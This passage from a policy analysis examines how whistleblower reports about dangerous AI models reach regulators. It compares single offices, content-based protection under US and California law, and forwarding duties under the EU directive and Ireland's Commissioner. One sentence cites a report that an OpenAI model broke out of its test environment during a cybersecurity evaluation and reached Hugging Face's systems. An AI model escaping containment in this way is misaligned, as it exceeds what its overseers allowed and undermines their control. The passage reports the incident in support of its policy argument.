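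Part (a) is harder, because there is no obvious regulator to receive it. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) describes a July 2026 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, which said the AI Security Institute had world-class technical capacity but relied on companies' voluntary cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action. The Office could ask the AI Security Institute's experts what the weapons results meant. It could also treat the release as a serious risk to the public, open its own investigation and demand the missing documents. But it could not stop the release, because the bill would let it order an organisation to change its conduct only if the organisation had breached the standards for handling whistleblowers' reports.

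The UK Parliament has not adopted the idea. Gareth Snell, a Labour MP, introduced the *Office of the Whistleblower Bill* in the House of Commons under a procedure that gives an MP ten minutes to argue for a new law. The proposed office would have set standards, offered disclosure and advice services, directed investigations and ordered redress for workers who suffered retaliation. Westminster Brief's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill* records no activity after the bill's introduction on 18 December 2024. The bill fell when the parliamentary session ended in 2026 because bills from individual members cannot carry over into the next session, according to the Institute for Government.

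A second attempt ended in July 2025. Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, had tabled an amendment to the government's Employment Rights Bill that would have created the Office within a year, but she chose not to move it, as Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* records. Ministers had published Grant Thornton's study of the whistleblowing framework two days earlier, and she argued that its findings left them no choice but to begin fundamental reform.

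The UK government has moved slowly on the proposal for an independent whistleblowing office. In February 2026 the minister Darren Jones told MPs he was happy to look at details of the proposal if its supporters wrote to him, according to Parallel Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026). In July the campaign group WhistleblowersUK, in *Whistleblowing Needs Champions* (2026), again called for an independent Office that would assess disclosures on their merits and coordinate regulators. The government's *Whistleblowing* consultation, which opened on 12 October 2026, asks for views on the whole whistleblowing framework and on paying rewards to people who report economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office.

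### Capture, staffing and abolition

If a government sends every report to one office, every report depends on how well that office works. The most serious concern is capture, in which officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to police, or the politicians who want those companies to grow. A captured office could set the weapons results aside, and no other agency would know they existed.

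The Lords bill shows how hard it is to guard against this. The secretary of state would appoint both the head of the Office and the board that oversees its work. As a check, the Office would have to report regularly to Parliament, and a tribunal could hear appeals against its decisions, including a finding that a complaint was frivolous. But the company might release the model before the tribunal ruled.

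A better safeguard is to legally protect reports to other agencies as well. An engineer who hears nothing for a month can then try another agency, and officials who know this have less to gain by burying the report. The risk of capture is therefore a much stronger argument against a single office if the law protects only reports made there. Dividing reports among several agencies may not be safer, since a report can also go unanswered when each agency expects another to act.

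Staffing is a more immediate problem. AIWI says that three dedicated staff members receive every report made to the AI Office. New York's new AI oversight office had only just made its first full-time hire on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). StateScoop also cites a November 2026 report by an association of state chief information officers, in which 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Those figures concern officials who direct their states' AI initiatives, so they are weak evidence about offices that receive whistleblower reports.

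An office may keep its intake staff small on purpose, because fewer people can leak reports if fewer open them. Three people at the intake desk may still have many investigators to support them. Spreading reports over ten agencies would not produce more experts. If a state can hire only a few people who understand weapons evaluations, they will probably see more of the relevant reports in one office than in ten. The New York unit is meant to work this way, with its specialists helping investigators elsewhere in the Attorney General's office. The arrangement fails if reports arrive faster than the specialists can read them, and workers outside the office would have no way to know this was happening.

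Governments can also close an office or take away its powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security lost the basis of its planned reporting system when one president revoked another's order. James created her AI unit within her own office, and a successor could presumably dissolve it. Congress could also override the state law the unit enforces. StateScoop reports that a coalition of state lawmakers wrote to Congress in June 2026 to oppose a federal proposal of this kind, which was still a discussion draft in November.

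A legislature can guard against the office closing by creating it by statute, so that closing it requires a vote, and by naming a second recipient to take over if it does close. It can also give the job to an office with many other duties, as New York did, because the portal would still be needed if the state lost interest in AI. These precautions matter most where the law protects only reports to one named office, because if that office closes, workers have no protected recipient until lawmakers choose another.

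### One office in every jurisdiction

AIWI hoped that the AI Office's channel would become a template for others, including one in California. If every government copied it, each would have its own single office, and workers would still have to choose among them. The engineer in the invented case nearly faces that choice already, because the AI Office wants reports about general-purpose models, New York's Attorney General wants reports from AI workers anywhere, and SB 53 points workers to California's Attorney General.

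The same thing can happen inside one jurisdiction. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) explains that a separate office in New York's Department of Financial Services registers large developers and will oversee their reports of safety incidents. After an accident, the company would send its account to that office, while an engineer who followed James's appeal would send a different account to the attorney general's office. Unless officials compare the two, they may not notice what the company left out. The AI Office runs three separate reporting tools for whistleblowers, members of the public with complaints, and companies that build on other companies' models.

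A worker who wants every relevant government to know must file several times, under different deadlines and protection rules. Each filing also gives the employer another chance to discover who made the report.

Three or four well-publicised offices are much easier to find than the right entry on a list of several dozen. Having more than one also partly addresses the worry that a single office could be captured or abolished, because an engineer whom officials ignore in one capital can write to another. The duplication would hardly matter if each office forwarded the reports it could not use, since a worker would then need to know only the nearest one.

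Existing arrangements for sharing reports across borders are limited. The referrals that AIWI describes go from the AI Office to EU member states, not to the UK, New York or California. California's officials have no stated way to send a report to a foreign regulator. The Lords bill would have let its Office share information abroad, but could not have required anyone there to act on a report or protect the person who made it.

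## Protecting workers whichever agency they tell

Reporting to several agencies would be much safer for a worker if the choice of agency did not affect legal protection. Under the third design, a court hearing a retaliation claim considers what the worker reported and whether the worker had reasonable grounds for it, whether or not the agency that received the report had authority over the matter.

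### The case for looking at content

Even officials find it hard to determine which agency has jurisdiction. The SEC and the agency that regulates US derivatives markets argued for years over which of them had power over cryptocurrencies. An engineer with two weeks before a release cannot be expected to settle a similar question about AI, and the answer may depend on facts that only the company knows, such as which customers relied on a safety document.

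The employer also has no good reason to care which agency a worker tells. If it would be wrong to fire an engineer for telling the SEC about a danger, it is hard to see why firing them for telling the Federal Trade Commission would be acceptable. Removing protection from workers who choose the wrong agency mostly punishes people who tried to help.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) describe a recent cybersecurity evaluation in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk and warned a government body beforehand, because the United States has no general whistleblower law and most protections for private-sector workers cover specific kinds of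 wrongdoing. The employee would have had to identify a suitable law and a suitable agency before the accident showed which ones mattered.

### Digital Realty Trust v. Somers

A 2018 Supreme Court case shows how the opposite rule can hurt workers. Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, said the company fired him soon after he told senior managers about suspected breaches of securities law. He had not told the SEC. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, which offers double back pay.

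Dodd-Frank bars retaliation for several kinds of disclosure, including those protected by the older Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which covers reports to managers, Congress and any federal regulatory or law enforcement agency. But Dodd-Frank also defines a "whistleblower" as someone who has given information to the SEC. All nine justices agreed that this definition limits who the retaliation ban protects, so Somers lost. He could not bring a Sarbanes-Oxley claim instead because he had missed its 180-day deadline.

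Somers had told no agency, but the Court's reasoning also applies to workers who tell the wrong one. A worker who reported a fraud to the FBI or a senator, and never to the SEC, would not meet the same definition. Someone who told both the SEC and a senator would keep Dodd-Frank protection, even if the employer retaliated only because of the report to the senator. A worker with a securities complaint is therefore safer writing to the SEC before, or at the same time as, anyone else.

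The justices saw a purpose in this rule, since Congress had wanted people to tell the SEC. A strict rule can steer reports to the agency best able to use them, but only if workers know about it, and many will first hear of it from a lawyer after they have lost their jobs. Dodd-Frank also steers reports more gently, by paying people between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their information leads to sanctions above $1 million. A legislature could reserve payments like these for reports to the right agency and still protect workers who told another one.

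### The recipient clause

The U.S. Congress has two versions of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act before it, S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House, with the same recipient clause. It protects a worker who provides information to any of the following outside the company:

- "the appropriate regulatory official or the Attorney General";
- "a regulatory or law enforcement agency";
- "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress".

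The first phrase alone would create the usual problem, because the bill does not define "appropriate". In a federal statute, "the Attorney General" ordinarily means the head of the US Department of Justice, so it probably does not include California's Attorney General.

The second phrase provides most of the protection because it omits the word "appropriate". An engineer who sends the missing weapons results to the SEC has told a regulatory agency, even though the SEC cannot order changes to a model. A later paragraph does include the word, protecting people who assist an investigation by "an appropriate regulatory or law enforcement agency". Someone who helps the wrong agency's investigators would do better to rely on the recipient clause, because handing over documents also counts as providing information.

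The third phrase covers every member of Congress, whatever committees they sit on. Britain's provision for MPs is much narrower because they count as recipients only for matters that the British list already assigns to someone.

Some public bodies may still fall outside the clause. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models, largely through voluntary agreements with developers. An employer could argue that the center neither regulates nor enforces the law. If a court agreed, the engineer could lose protection for reporting to the center, even though it is one of the few federal bodies able to understand a weapons evaluation.

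It is unclear whether the bill protects workers who report to state agencies. Sarbanes-Oxley has a very similar list but specifies a "Federal" agency, and a court might conclude that the bill's drafters left the word out on purpose. California's Attorney General would then qualify as a law enforcement agency. But the only violations of law the bill covers are federal, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of federal agencies. Gitau and colleagues want the clause to name state regulators and state attorneys general, which would settle the matter before a worker had to test it in court.

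The bill probably doesn't cover reports to **foreign agencies**. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a gun law covering people convicted "in any court" applied only to convictions in American courts. A judge could read "a regulatory agency" in the same way, so the engineer can't count on the bill for a report to the EU's AI Office or Britain's Information Commissioner.

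### What the report must contain

A wide choice of recipients helps a worker only if the bill covers the information reported. It covers information that the worker reasonably believes shows one of two things. The first is an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI. The second is an "AI violation", which means either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

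Part (b) of the hypothetical case, the false statement to investors, qualifies most easily because securities fraud violates federal law. The engineer could report it to the SEC, the FBI or a member of Congress.

Part (c), the private chats, may not qualify because British and EU privacy laws are not federal law. The engineer would need to point to a possible violation of federal law, such as a broken promise to customers that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue.

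Part (a), the missing weapons results, may violate SB 53, but that is a state law. To be protected, the engineer would have to say that the model poses a substantial and specific danger and that the company has not responded properly. The bill's standard for danger is lower than SB 53's standard for catastrophic risk because the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about the company's response. They argue that a worker would have to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the response, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any safeguard, however cosmetic. They may overstate the burden, since the worker needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But an engineer in a large company may not know what other teams have done about a danger, and the employer could argue that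 the belief was therefore unreasonable. Workers might still have to research the company's safeguards, even though they would no longer have to research jurisdiction.

### Where the bill stands

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act still appears to be only a proposal in December 2026. Members of the U.S. Congress introduced Senate and House versions on 15 May 2025. The Senate version went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and the House version went to the Committee on Education and Workforce. PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, an undated tracking page, lists the Senate bill as still in committee. If Congress does not pass the Act before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, both bills will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

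Its sponsors have also tried a faster route. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the amendment among more than 200 that senators filed on 24 June. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning senators could take it up later but had not yet considered it. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed a defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had done so.

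Two other proposals overlap with it. Section 113 of the Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft bill, would protect employees and independent contractors who provide information about "AI violations", as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have since introduced the part of the draft on independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

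Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced the other proposal in October in *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). It would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at workplaces under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission. Workers would still face a milder form of the jurisdiction problem, because they would have to know whether the commission has power over their employer. The commission has jurisdiction over most companies, but federal law excludes banks and many nonprofits.

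### California's section 1102.5

California already protects workers whichever government agency they tell, though only when they report suspected lawbreaking. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code bars employers from retaliating against an employee who tells "a government or law enforcement agency" about a suspected violation. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information shows a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule.

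The section does not require the agency to have power over the violation, or even to be a regulator. It is the older statute that would let the engineer report the missing weapons results to the Office of Emergency Services. It also seems to include New York's Attorney General, since it does not limit the agencies to Californian ones. It is less certain whether it includes foreign agencies.

Section 1102.5 also protects employees regardless of their job. A software engineer outside the safety team, whom SB 53 does not cover, could use it to report the same omission.

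The section does not cover warnings about a danger that breaks no law, a gap that SB 53 and the federal bill try to fix. Part (c) is similarly difficult because a breach of British or EU privacy law is not a breach of state or federal law. The section also lets employers act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets, and an AI company would very likely say that its weapons tests are trade secrets.

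### Trade secrets

A law against retaliation does not necessarily stop a company from suing a worker for disclosing its secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court, addresses part of this problem. It gives people immunity under both federal and state trade secret law for confidential disclosures to officials and attorneys, and separately covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit.

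A worker in the United States can make the disclosure to any official at any level of government. However, the worker must make it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, which is a problem for part (a).

If the engineer suspects that leaving out the weapons results broke SB 53, the immunity from trade secret suits should cover a confidential report to California's Attorney General, since "law" includes state law. If the company properly noted a redaction, or published everything and went ahead with the release, the engineer may suspect no violation. SB 53 would still protect a covered employee from dismissal for reporting a catastrophic danger, but the immunity would not apply under its text. A judge might well refuse to punish a confidential warning about weapons of mass destruction, but the engineer could not be sure of that before reporting.

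Even when the violation is clear, the company could use the word "solely" to contest the immunity. Most engineers in this position would want to stop the release as well as report a breach, so the company's lawyers could say that the disclosure had two purposes. The immunity may also fail to prevent a lawsuit. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and said he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the employee had not yet established the facts that would entitle him to immunity.

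The gap could also weaken the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill protects a "lawful act" of providing information, so an employer could argue that a disclosure in breach of trade secret law was not lawful and that the worker deserved to be fired. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for every disclosure that a whistleblower law protects. Congress could achieve much of this by extending the 2016 immunity to reports of a substantial and specific danger.

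### Telling the public

If protection depends only on content, it is natural to ask why the recipient has to be a public official. AIWI gave two answers in July 2026. In the paper on the federal bill, Gitau and colleagues recommend protecting a public disclosure in any of three situations:

- The worker has already reported through other channels, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time.
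- The worker reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
- The worker reasonably believes that reporting through other channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or concealment of evidence.

These conditions resemble the British ones for telling someone who is not on the approved list. Yet in their general guide, Ganz and Koch, who also co-wrote the paper on the bill, advise against protecting public disclosures, because that would be unprecedented in the United States.

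Protecting workers whichever agency they tell has a precedent in the law for government employees. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects "any disclosure" of a "substantial and specific danger", a phrase the AI bill borrows, unless a statute specifically prohibits the disclosure or the information is classified. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that the government planned to take marshals off certain overnight flights during a hijacking alert. He complained to a supervisor and to an inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter. Members of Congress objected, and the government reversed its decision within a day. It later fired him, but in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that no statute had specifically prohibited his disclosure.

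MacLean's case is good evidence that publicity can work when official channels fail, but it is less helpful for part (a), where the evidence may include prompts that help people make weapons. Gitau and colleagues would exclude classified information from public disclosure, but a private company's test results are often unclassified. An engineer who feared an imminent release could therefore give the prompts to a newspaper and claim protection. The proposal would be safer with a second exclusion for technical details that could cause serious harm.

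### A protected report can still go nowhere

The most obvious objection to this design is that it protects the worker but doesn't ensure that the report reaches an agency that can act on it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not require the agency that receives a report to acknowledge it, act on it or send it to anyone else. If the engineer sends the weapons results to the SEC, they may keep their job while the results sit in a securities regulator's files and the model goes on sale. Ganz and Koch accept the point and consider it "equally important" to have an agency with the power to act.

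Supporters can reply that a frightened worker may report nothing, and that an agency can do more with a misdirected report than with none. Protection would also let the engineer write to the FBI and a senator without further legal risk if the SEC had not answered after a week. Members of Congress cannot order a company to change its model, but they can ask several agencies what they are doing.

This reply works better for slow problems than for urgent ones. The engineer has to realise that the first agency is doing nothing, which is hard because agencies often keep quiet about investigations. With two weeks before the release, the engineer may have time to recover from only one wrong choice of agency.

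The remedy is to give the recipient a duty as well. The Great American AI Act draft does something similar for the private organisations that would audit AI companies. According to DLA Piper, these auditors could refer violations to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general, and would have to do so when a matter involves imminent catastrophic risk. Congress could put the same duty on an agency that receives a worker's warning.

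### More recipients, more leaks

Security is a more serious objection for AI than for most industries. Congress has 535 voting members, and the country has more than 17,000 state and local law enforcement agencies. If a court reads the bill to include state and local bodies, the engineer could send a file of dangerous prompts to a small-town police department and still be protected. Few of these recipients have secure systems for handling it. Members of Congress also have constitutional immunity for what they say in Congress, which allowed Senator Mike Gravel to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting in 1971.

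Congress already accepted some of this risk when it let workers give trade secrets to officials at every level of government. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority can go to prison. The AI bill does not require workers to report in confidence, but its sponsors could add that requirement without shortening the list of recipients.

The dangerous material is also usually a small part of a report. The engineer can tell the SEC that the model failed its weapons tests, when it failed them and who knew, without attaching the prompts. Lawmakers could protect the engineer for giving that information to any agency, but protect disclosure of the prompts only to a few offices with secure storage and cleared staff. LawAI's compromise would limit recipients for a whole class of dangers, whereas this one would limit them only for the most hazardous details. The engineer would still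 have to judge which details were hazardous, and should not lose protection for the rest of the report because of a reasonable mistake.

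## Rules that oblige the first agency to pass a report on

If the law only protects the worker, a misdirected report stays with the agency that received it. The fourth design requires that agency to send the report to a body with power over the matter. This is a no-wrong-door rule if the worker also keeps legal protection.

### Why the agency should do the work

Few workers report their employer to the government more than once, while officials deal with other agencies regularly. Officials can also make enquiries that a worker can't easily make. In Ireland, the Protected Disclosures Commissioner's main job is to find the right recipient for whistleblowers' reports. His staff ask possible recipients what they cover, without revealing who made the report.

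Even then, the right agency can be hard to find. The *Annual Report 2025* of the Commissioner's office (OPDC) describes an anonymous report about a company importing products without the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that goods meet EU requirements. The worker sent it to the tax authority, which kept the parts within its remit and passed the rest to the Commissioner. The Commissioner chose the National Standards Authority, whose remit includes certifying products, but the authority objected that it had no power to investigate or prosecute the offences. After more research, the Commissioner agreed and sent the report to the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (CCPC), which accepted it. A worker with only a list of recipients would have had to work this out alone, and might have given up after the tax authority.

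A duty to pass reports on gives an agency an easy way to get rid of a difficult case. Officials may also spend time forwarding complaints that have little to do with wrongdoing. The Irish Commissioner, Ger Deering, writes that a considerable number of the reports he sees are workplace grievances or personal disputes. Three people sent his office 66 reports between them in 2025. How serious these problems are depends on the details of the transfer, especially on whether the second agency can refuse the report.

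### The duty in the EU directive

The main model is the EU's whistleblower directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2019, consolidated text). Article 11(6) applies to "any authority" that receives a report but lacks the competence, or legal power, to address the breach. Member states must ensure that this authority sends the report to the competent one securely and within a reasonable time, and that the worker is told of the transfer without delay.

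"Any authority" includes public bodies that a member state never designated to receive whistleblowers' reports, so a transport ministry that gets a letter about an AI model would have to pass it on.

The duty in Article 11(6) begins only when the first authority lacks power over the breach. If two authorities both have power, the article does not require either to tell the other, so it does little about cases where each assumes the other is acting. It also applies only if a competent authority exists. The directive covers breaches of EU law, so an official warned about a danger that breaks no rule has no duty under the directive to find someone who can help.

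Article 12(3) covers a report that reaches the right authority but the wrong member of staff. That person must not disclose anything that might identify the worker or the accused, and must promptly forward the report "without modification" to the colleagues responsible for handling reports. This rule applies only within a single authority, so it does not ban editing reports that travel between agencies. Article 11(6) requires an authority to transmit the report itself, which suggests the whole of it. However, an official who sent only an extract could point out that the drafters included the words "without modification" in Article 12(3) but left them out of Article 11(6).

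Under Article 16(4) of the directive, an authority may use and disclose trade secrets as far as proper follow-up requires. Its officials therefore have less reason to remove technical detail than officials in California, who must strongly consider the risk to trade secrets before sharing anything.

The worker's protection depends on where the report went first. Article 6 protects people who report through a designated authority's channels if they reasonably believe the information is true and within the directive's scope. It does not require them to choose the authority with power over that breach, so a worker who picks the wrong designated authority should remain protected.

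A worker who writes to a body that was never designated may not be protected, even though that body must forward the letter. NEIWA (2026), a network of European whistleblowing authorities, told the European Commission that some member states give no legal protection to people who report directly to the police or public prosecutor. The directive does not settle whether a later transfer to a designated authority would give them protection. For these workers, the directive falls short of a no-wrong-door rule, because they can be fired without a remedy even if their report reaches the right agency.

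National laws may fall short of the directive as well. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) found in April that all 27 member states had passed laws to implement it, but that none was fully compliant. It is hard to tell how well the transfer duty works across the EU, because Article 27 calls for annual figures on reports, investigations and money recovered, but not on transfers. NEIWA also found that many governments supply incomplete figures that cannot be compared.

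### AI Act breaches and the AI Office

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, a law firm's copy of that article of the AI Act, shows that the directive applies both to "the reporting of infringements" of the Act and to the protection of the people who report them. The directive has applied to these breaches since 2 August 2026, so a national authority that receives a report of an AI Act breach outside its remit must now pass it on.

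Article 87 covers infringements, and a company cannot infringe a duty that does not yet apply. The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a worker worried about such a system may have to rely on product safety or privacy law. Koivula and Koch, in a 2025 guide that explains the directive to AI workers, also thought it unclear whether Article 87 would help someone who reported risks from a model that a company used only internally.

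Article 11(6) probably does not bind the AI Office. The EU addressed the directive to the member states, and Article 5 defines a competent authority as a national one. A lawyer could argue that the AI Act is a regulation, which can bind EU bodies directly, and that its Article 87 applies the directive to every report of an AI Act breach, including those made to the AI Office. But the directive's wording counts against that argument, because it imposes the transfer duty through national governments. AIWI describes the office's commitment to the directive's confidentiality standards as voluntary, and unprecedented for an EU-level body. A worker whose report the AI Office failed to refer would therefore have trouble proving that the office had broken the directive.

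Workers do not lose protection by reporting to the AI Office, because Article 6(4) protects people who report to EU bodies on the same conditions as those who report to national authorities.

Transfers from national authorities to EU bodies have a similar weakness. The "competent authority" in Article 11(6) means a national one, so Article 11(2)(f) governs reports that belong with an EU body. Under that provision, national authorities pass the information on "as appropriate", where EU or national law provides for it. If an engineer in Paris sends the missing weapons results to a French regulator that has no power over general-purpose models, the right recipient is the AI Office, but the directive would not oblige the regulator to send the report there unless there were a separate legal basis for doing so.

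Before the AI Office opened its own channel, Koivula and Koch expected workers to get the strongest protection by reporting to national authorities, which could then refer cases to EU bodies. A worker with a report about a general-purpose model can now take it directly to the AI Office, and Article 6(4) should give them the same protection. Going through a national authority first adds a transfer that the directive only loosely requires.

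### Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner

Several member states have a central office that can redirect reports. Koivula and Koch mention Germany's Federal Office of Justice and France's Defender of Rights. Ireland's Commissioner, who started work in January 2023, is unusual because his main job is to pass reports on.

The Commissioner receives reports from workers, ministers and the regulators on Ireland's list of prescribed persons. A minister who receives a report must send it to him within ten days, without considering the allegations. Under section 10C of the Law Reform Commission's *Protected Disclosures Act 2014* (2014), an updated version of the Irish statute, he first tries to identify a suitable prescribed person. If there is none, or if sending the report to that person would create a serious risk of retaliation or of someone destroying evidence, he looks for an "other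 suitable person", which can be any body he thinks appropriate. If he finds neither, he keeps the report and follows it up himself, as the "recipient of last resort".

The Commissioner's power to choose an "other suitable person" avoids a problem with Britain's list. When he sends a report to an unlisted body, that body must by law acknowledge and assess it. He can therefore make the body an official recipient for that one report without waiting for a minister to amend the list. Ireland had no prescribed person for AI when Koivula and Koch wrote, but a worker could still have sent the Commissioner a report about an AI company and left him to find a suitable recipient.

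These rules can produce odd results. The Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), which inspects health and social care, also monitors certain accommodation centres for people seeking asylum, but ministers had not added this work to its entry on the list. When a worker reported a problem at one of the centres, HIQA passed the report to the Commissioner, who sent it straight back to HIQA as an "other suitable person". This removed the risk that a tribunal would later find that the worker had reported in the wrong way. Updating the list would have been simpler, and OPDC understood that HIQA had asked for this several times.

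The Commissioner's office received 411 reports in 2025, up from 262 the year before. It sent on all or part of 383, accepted all or part of 17, and left decisions on 33 until 2026. It also sent on most reports in its first year, 267 of 283, according to Echo Live's *Gaps in legislation impacting work of new Protected Disclosures Commission* (2024).

Some Irish regulators now get many of their reports this way. The Health and Safety Authority received 63 of its 96 reports in 2025 by transfer from the Commissioner or another prescribed person (HSA's *Annual Report of Protected Disclosures 2025*). The CCPC received four of its ten reports from the Commissioner (CCPC's *Protected Disclosures Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

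These figures count forwarded reports and do not show whether anybody fixed a problem. The Commissioner has no power to supervise recipients or to hear appeals from workers who think a recipient ignored them.

Reports that he keeps have poor prospects. Legal Guide's *Disclosure Enforcement* explains that he can demand documents and enter premises, with a warrant if necessary, when he follows up a report himself. But he cannot punish anyone or order them to change their conduct. In 2025 he accepted some reports about sports clubs and voluntary bodies because he could find nobody responsible for them, and he expected limited results. His office can also be slow. Five reports that it had accepted in 2023 were still open at the start of 2025, and one was still open at the end of that year.

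Irish law, like British law, covers dangers to health and safety even when no rule has been broken. If the company in the invented case had published everything and was about to release the model lawfully, the Commissioner would still have to find someone to assess a worker's warning, or assess it himself. He could then refer it to a body with enforcement powers, if one existed, and tell ministers about the gap in the law, but he could not delay the release.

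### A transfer step by step

Under the directive, a designated authority must acknowledge a report within seven days, unless the worker asks it not to or doing so might expose them. An authority the state never designated must still pass the report on, but has no such deadline for acknowledging it.

The agency then checks whether the matter is within its remit. The directive sets no specific time limit for this check, but requires the agency to transmit the report within a reasonable time. Ireland gives its Commissioner 14 calendar days to choose a recipient, with extensions in exceptional cases. He needed extensions for 72 reports in 2025, partly because of the Christmas holidays, and calls the time limits unrealistic. He saves some time by not assessing whether the allegations are plausible or whether the whistleblower legally counts as a worker. Reports written with AI tools slow him down,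 and his office finds that they are longer and sometimes full of invented legal references.

When a report covers several subjects, the Commissioner must also decide whether to split it between agencies or send all of it to the one best placed to deal with the whole. The directive does not mention this decision. If he sends the report to more than one agency, he tells each of them so. This would help in the invented case, because a financial regulator that knew who held the weapons results could ask for them.

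The directive does not require the worker's consent to the transfer, but it does require explicit consent before an agency reveals the worker's identity to anyone beyond the "authorised staff members" who receive or follow up reports, with an exception for some investigations and court cases. The text does not make clear whether those staff include officials at the second agency, so a cautious agency would ask for the worker's consent first or remove the name from the report.

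The first agency must send the report securely, but the directive does not prescribe a format or require a covering explanation. The Irish Commissioner includes an explanation of why he chose the recipient and what it has to do next.

The largest gap in the directive is that it names nobody to decide whether the second agency is responsible for the report. The second agency must follow the report up diligently if it has power over the breach, and otherwise must pass it on in turn. Two agencies could each sincerely believe that the other was responsible, and send the report back and forth while both claimed to be obeying Article 11(6). The first agency could also argue that its responsibility ended when it sent the report.

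In Ireland, a recipient has seven days to object that a report is outside its remit. The Commissioner then has 14 days to accept the objection and find another recipient, or to reject it, and his decision is final. Recipients objected to 43 reports in 2025. He accepted 14 of those objections, equal to about 4% of the reports he had transmitted. This suggests his first choice of recipient was usually defensible, although recipients complained that a week was too short to study a complicated report, and some may have missed their chance to object.

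A final decision can still leave a report with a body that has little ability to use it. In one case, a worker complained about legal compliance, computer systems and bullying at a public body. The Commissioner sent the bullying allegations to the Workplace Relations Commission, Ireland's employment disputes body. He proposed to send the rest to the chair of the public body's audit and risk committee, because the report implicated senior managers. The chair asked not to receive it, citing a lack of staff, liability insurance and any means of acting on wrongdoing. The Commissioner sent it anyway because he could find nobody more suitable, and the chair accepted it. If he had to place a report about a dangerous AI model, he might also have to send it to a poorly suited body because there was no better option.

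Irish law is clearer about who is responsible once a recipient has accepted a report. The body that first assesses the report remains responsible for giving the worker feedback, even if it later refers the matter elsewhere.

The last step is to notify the worker, which the directive requires "without delay". This notice comes too late for the worker to stop the transfer, and the Irish Act gives workers no right to object to the Commissioner's choice of recipient. This can be serious because he sometimes chooses the head of the organisation that the worker has accused. He must first consider the risk of retaliation and of lost evidence, but one woman has gone to court over his decision to send her report to the Department of Defence, where she said a senior official was implicated. The main hearing had not taken place when OPDC published its annual report in April 2026. In an earlier case,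 a judge confirmed that the Commissioner has broad discretion over recipients, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Protected Disclosures Commissioner publishes annual report for 2024*.

An AI engineer could learn from the notice that their report had gone to their own chief executive. Lawmakers could prevent this by giving workers two or three days to object before an agency transfers their report.

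#### Does the deadline restart?

A competent authority must give the worker feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The directive does not specify what happens to this deadline when one agency forwards a report to another. If the first agency takes two months to forward the report and the deadline still runs from the original submission, the second agency has one month left. If the deadline restarts, the worker may wait five months in all, or eight in a justified case.

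A restart seems the more natural reading, because the directive places the duty on each competent authority, and an authority can't follow up a report it hasn't received. The opposite reading would be fairer to workers, who can't control how long the first agency takes.

The start date of the feedback period also affects the right to go public. Article 15 protects workers who turn to the press or the public after an authority has failed to take appropriate action within that period. A worker who contacts a newspaper three months after the first report could lose protection if a court counts from the date the second agency received it. Imminent danger to the public would be a separate ground for protection, but a breach of privacy rules might not qualify. Officials could avoid the problem by stating the new deadline in the notice of transfer.

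### When signposting is better

If an agency only tells workers where else to report, they have to find the right form, explain the matter again and perhaps reveal their identity to more officials. Some will give up at that point without the first agency finding out.

Signposting does have advantages. An official can do it in one phone call, which may matter if the model is due for release in two weeks. The worker also keeps control over who sees the report. Signposting is also useful when the right recipient is abroad and the first agency has no legal power to send anything there.

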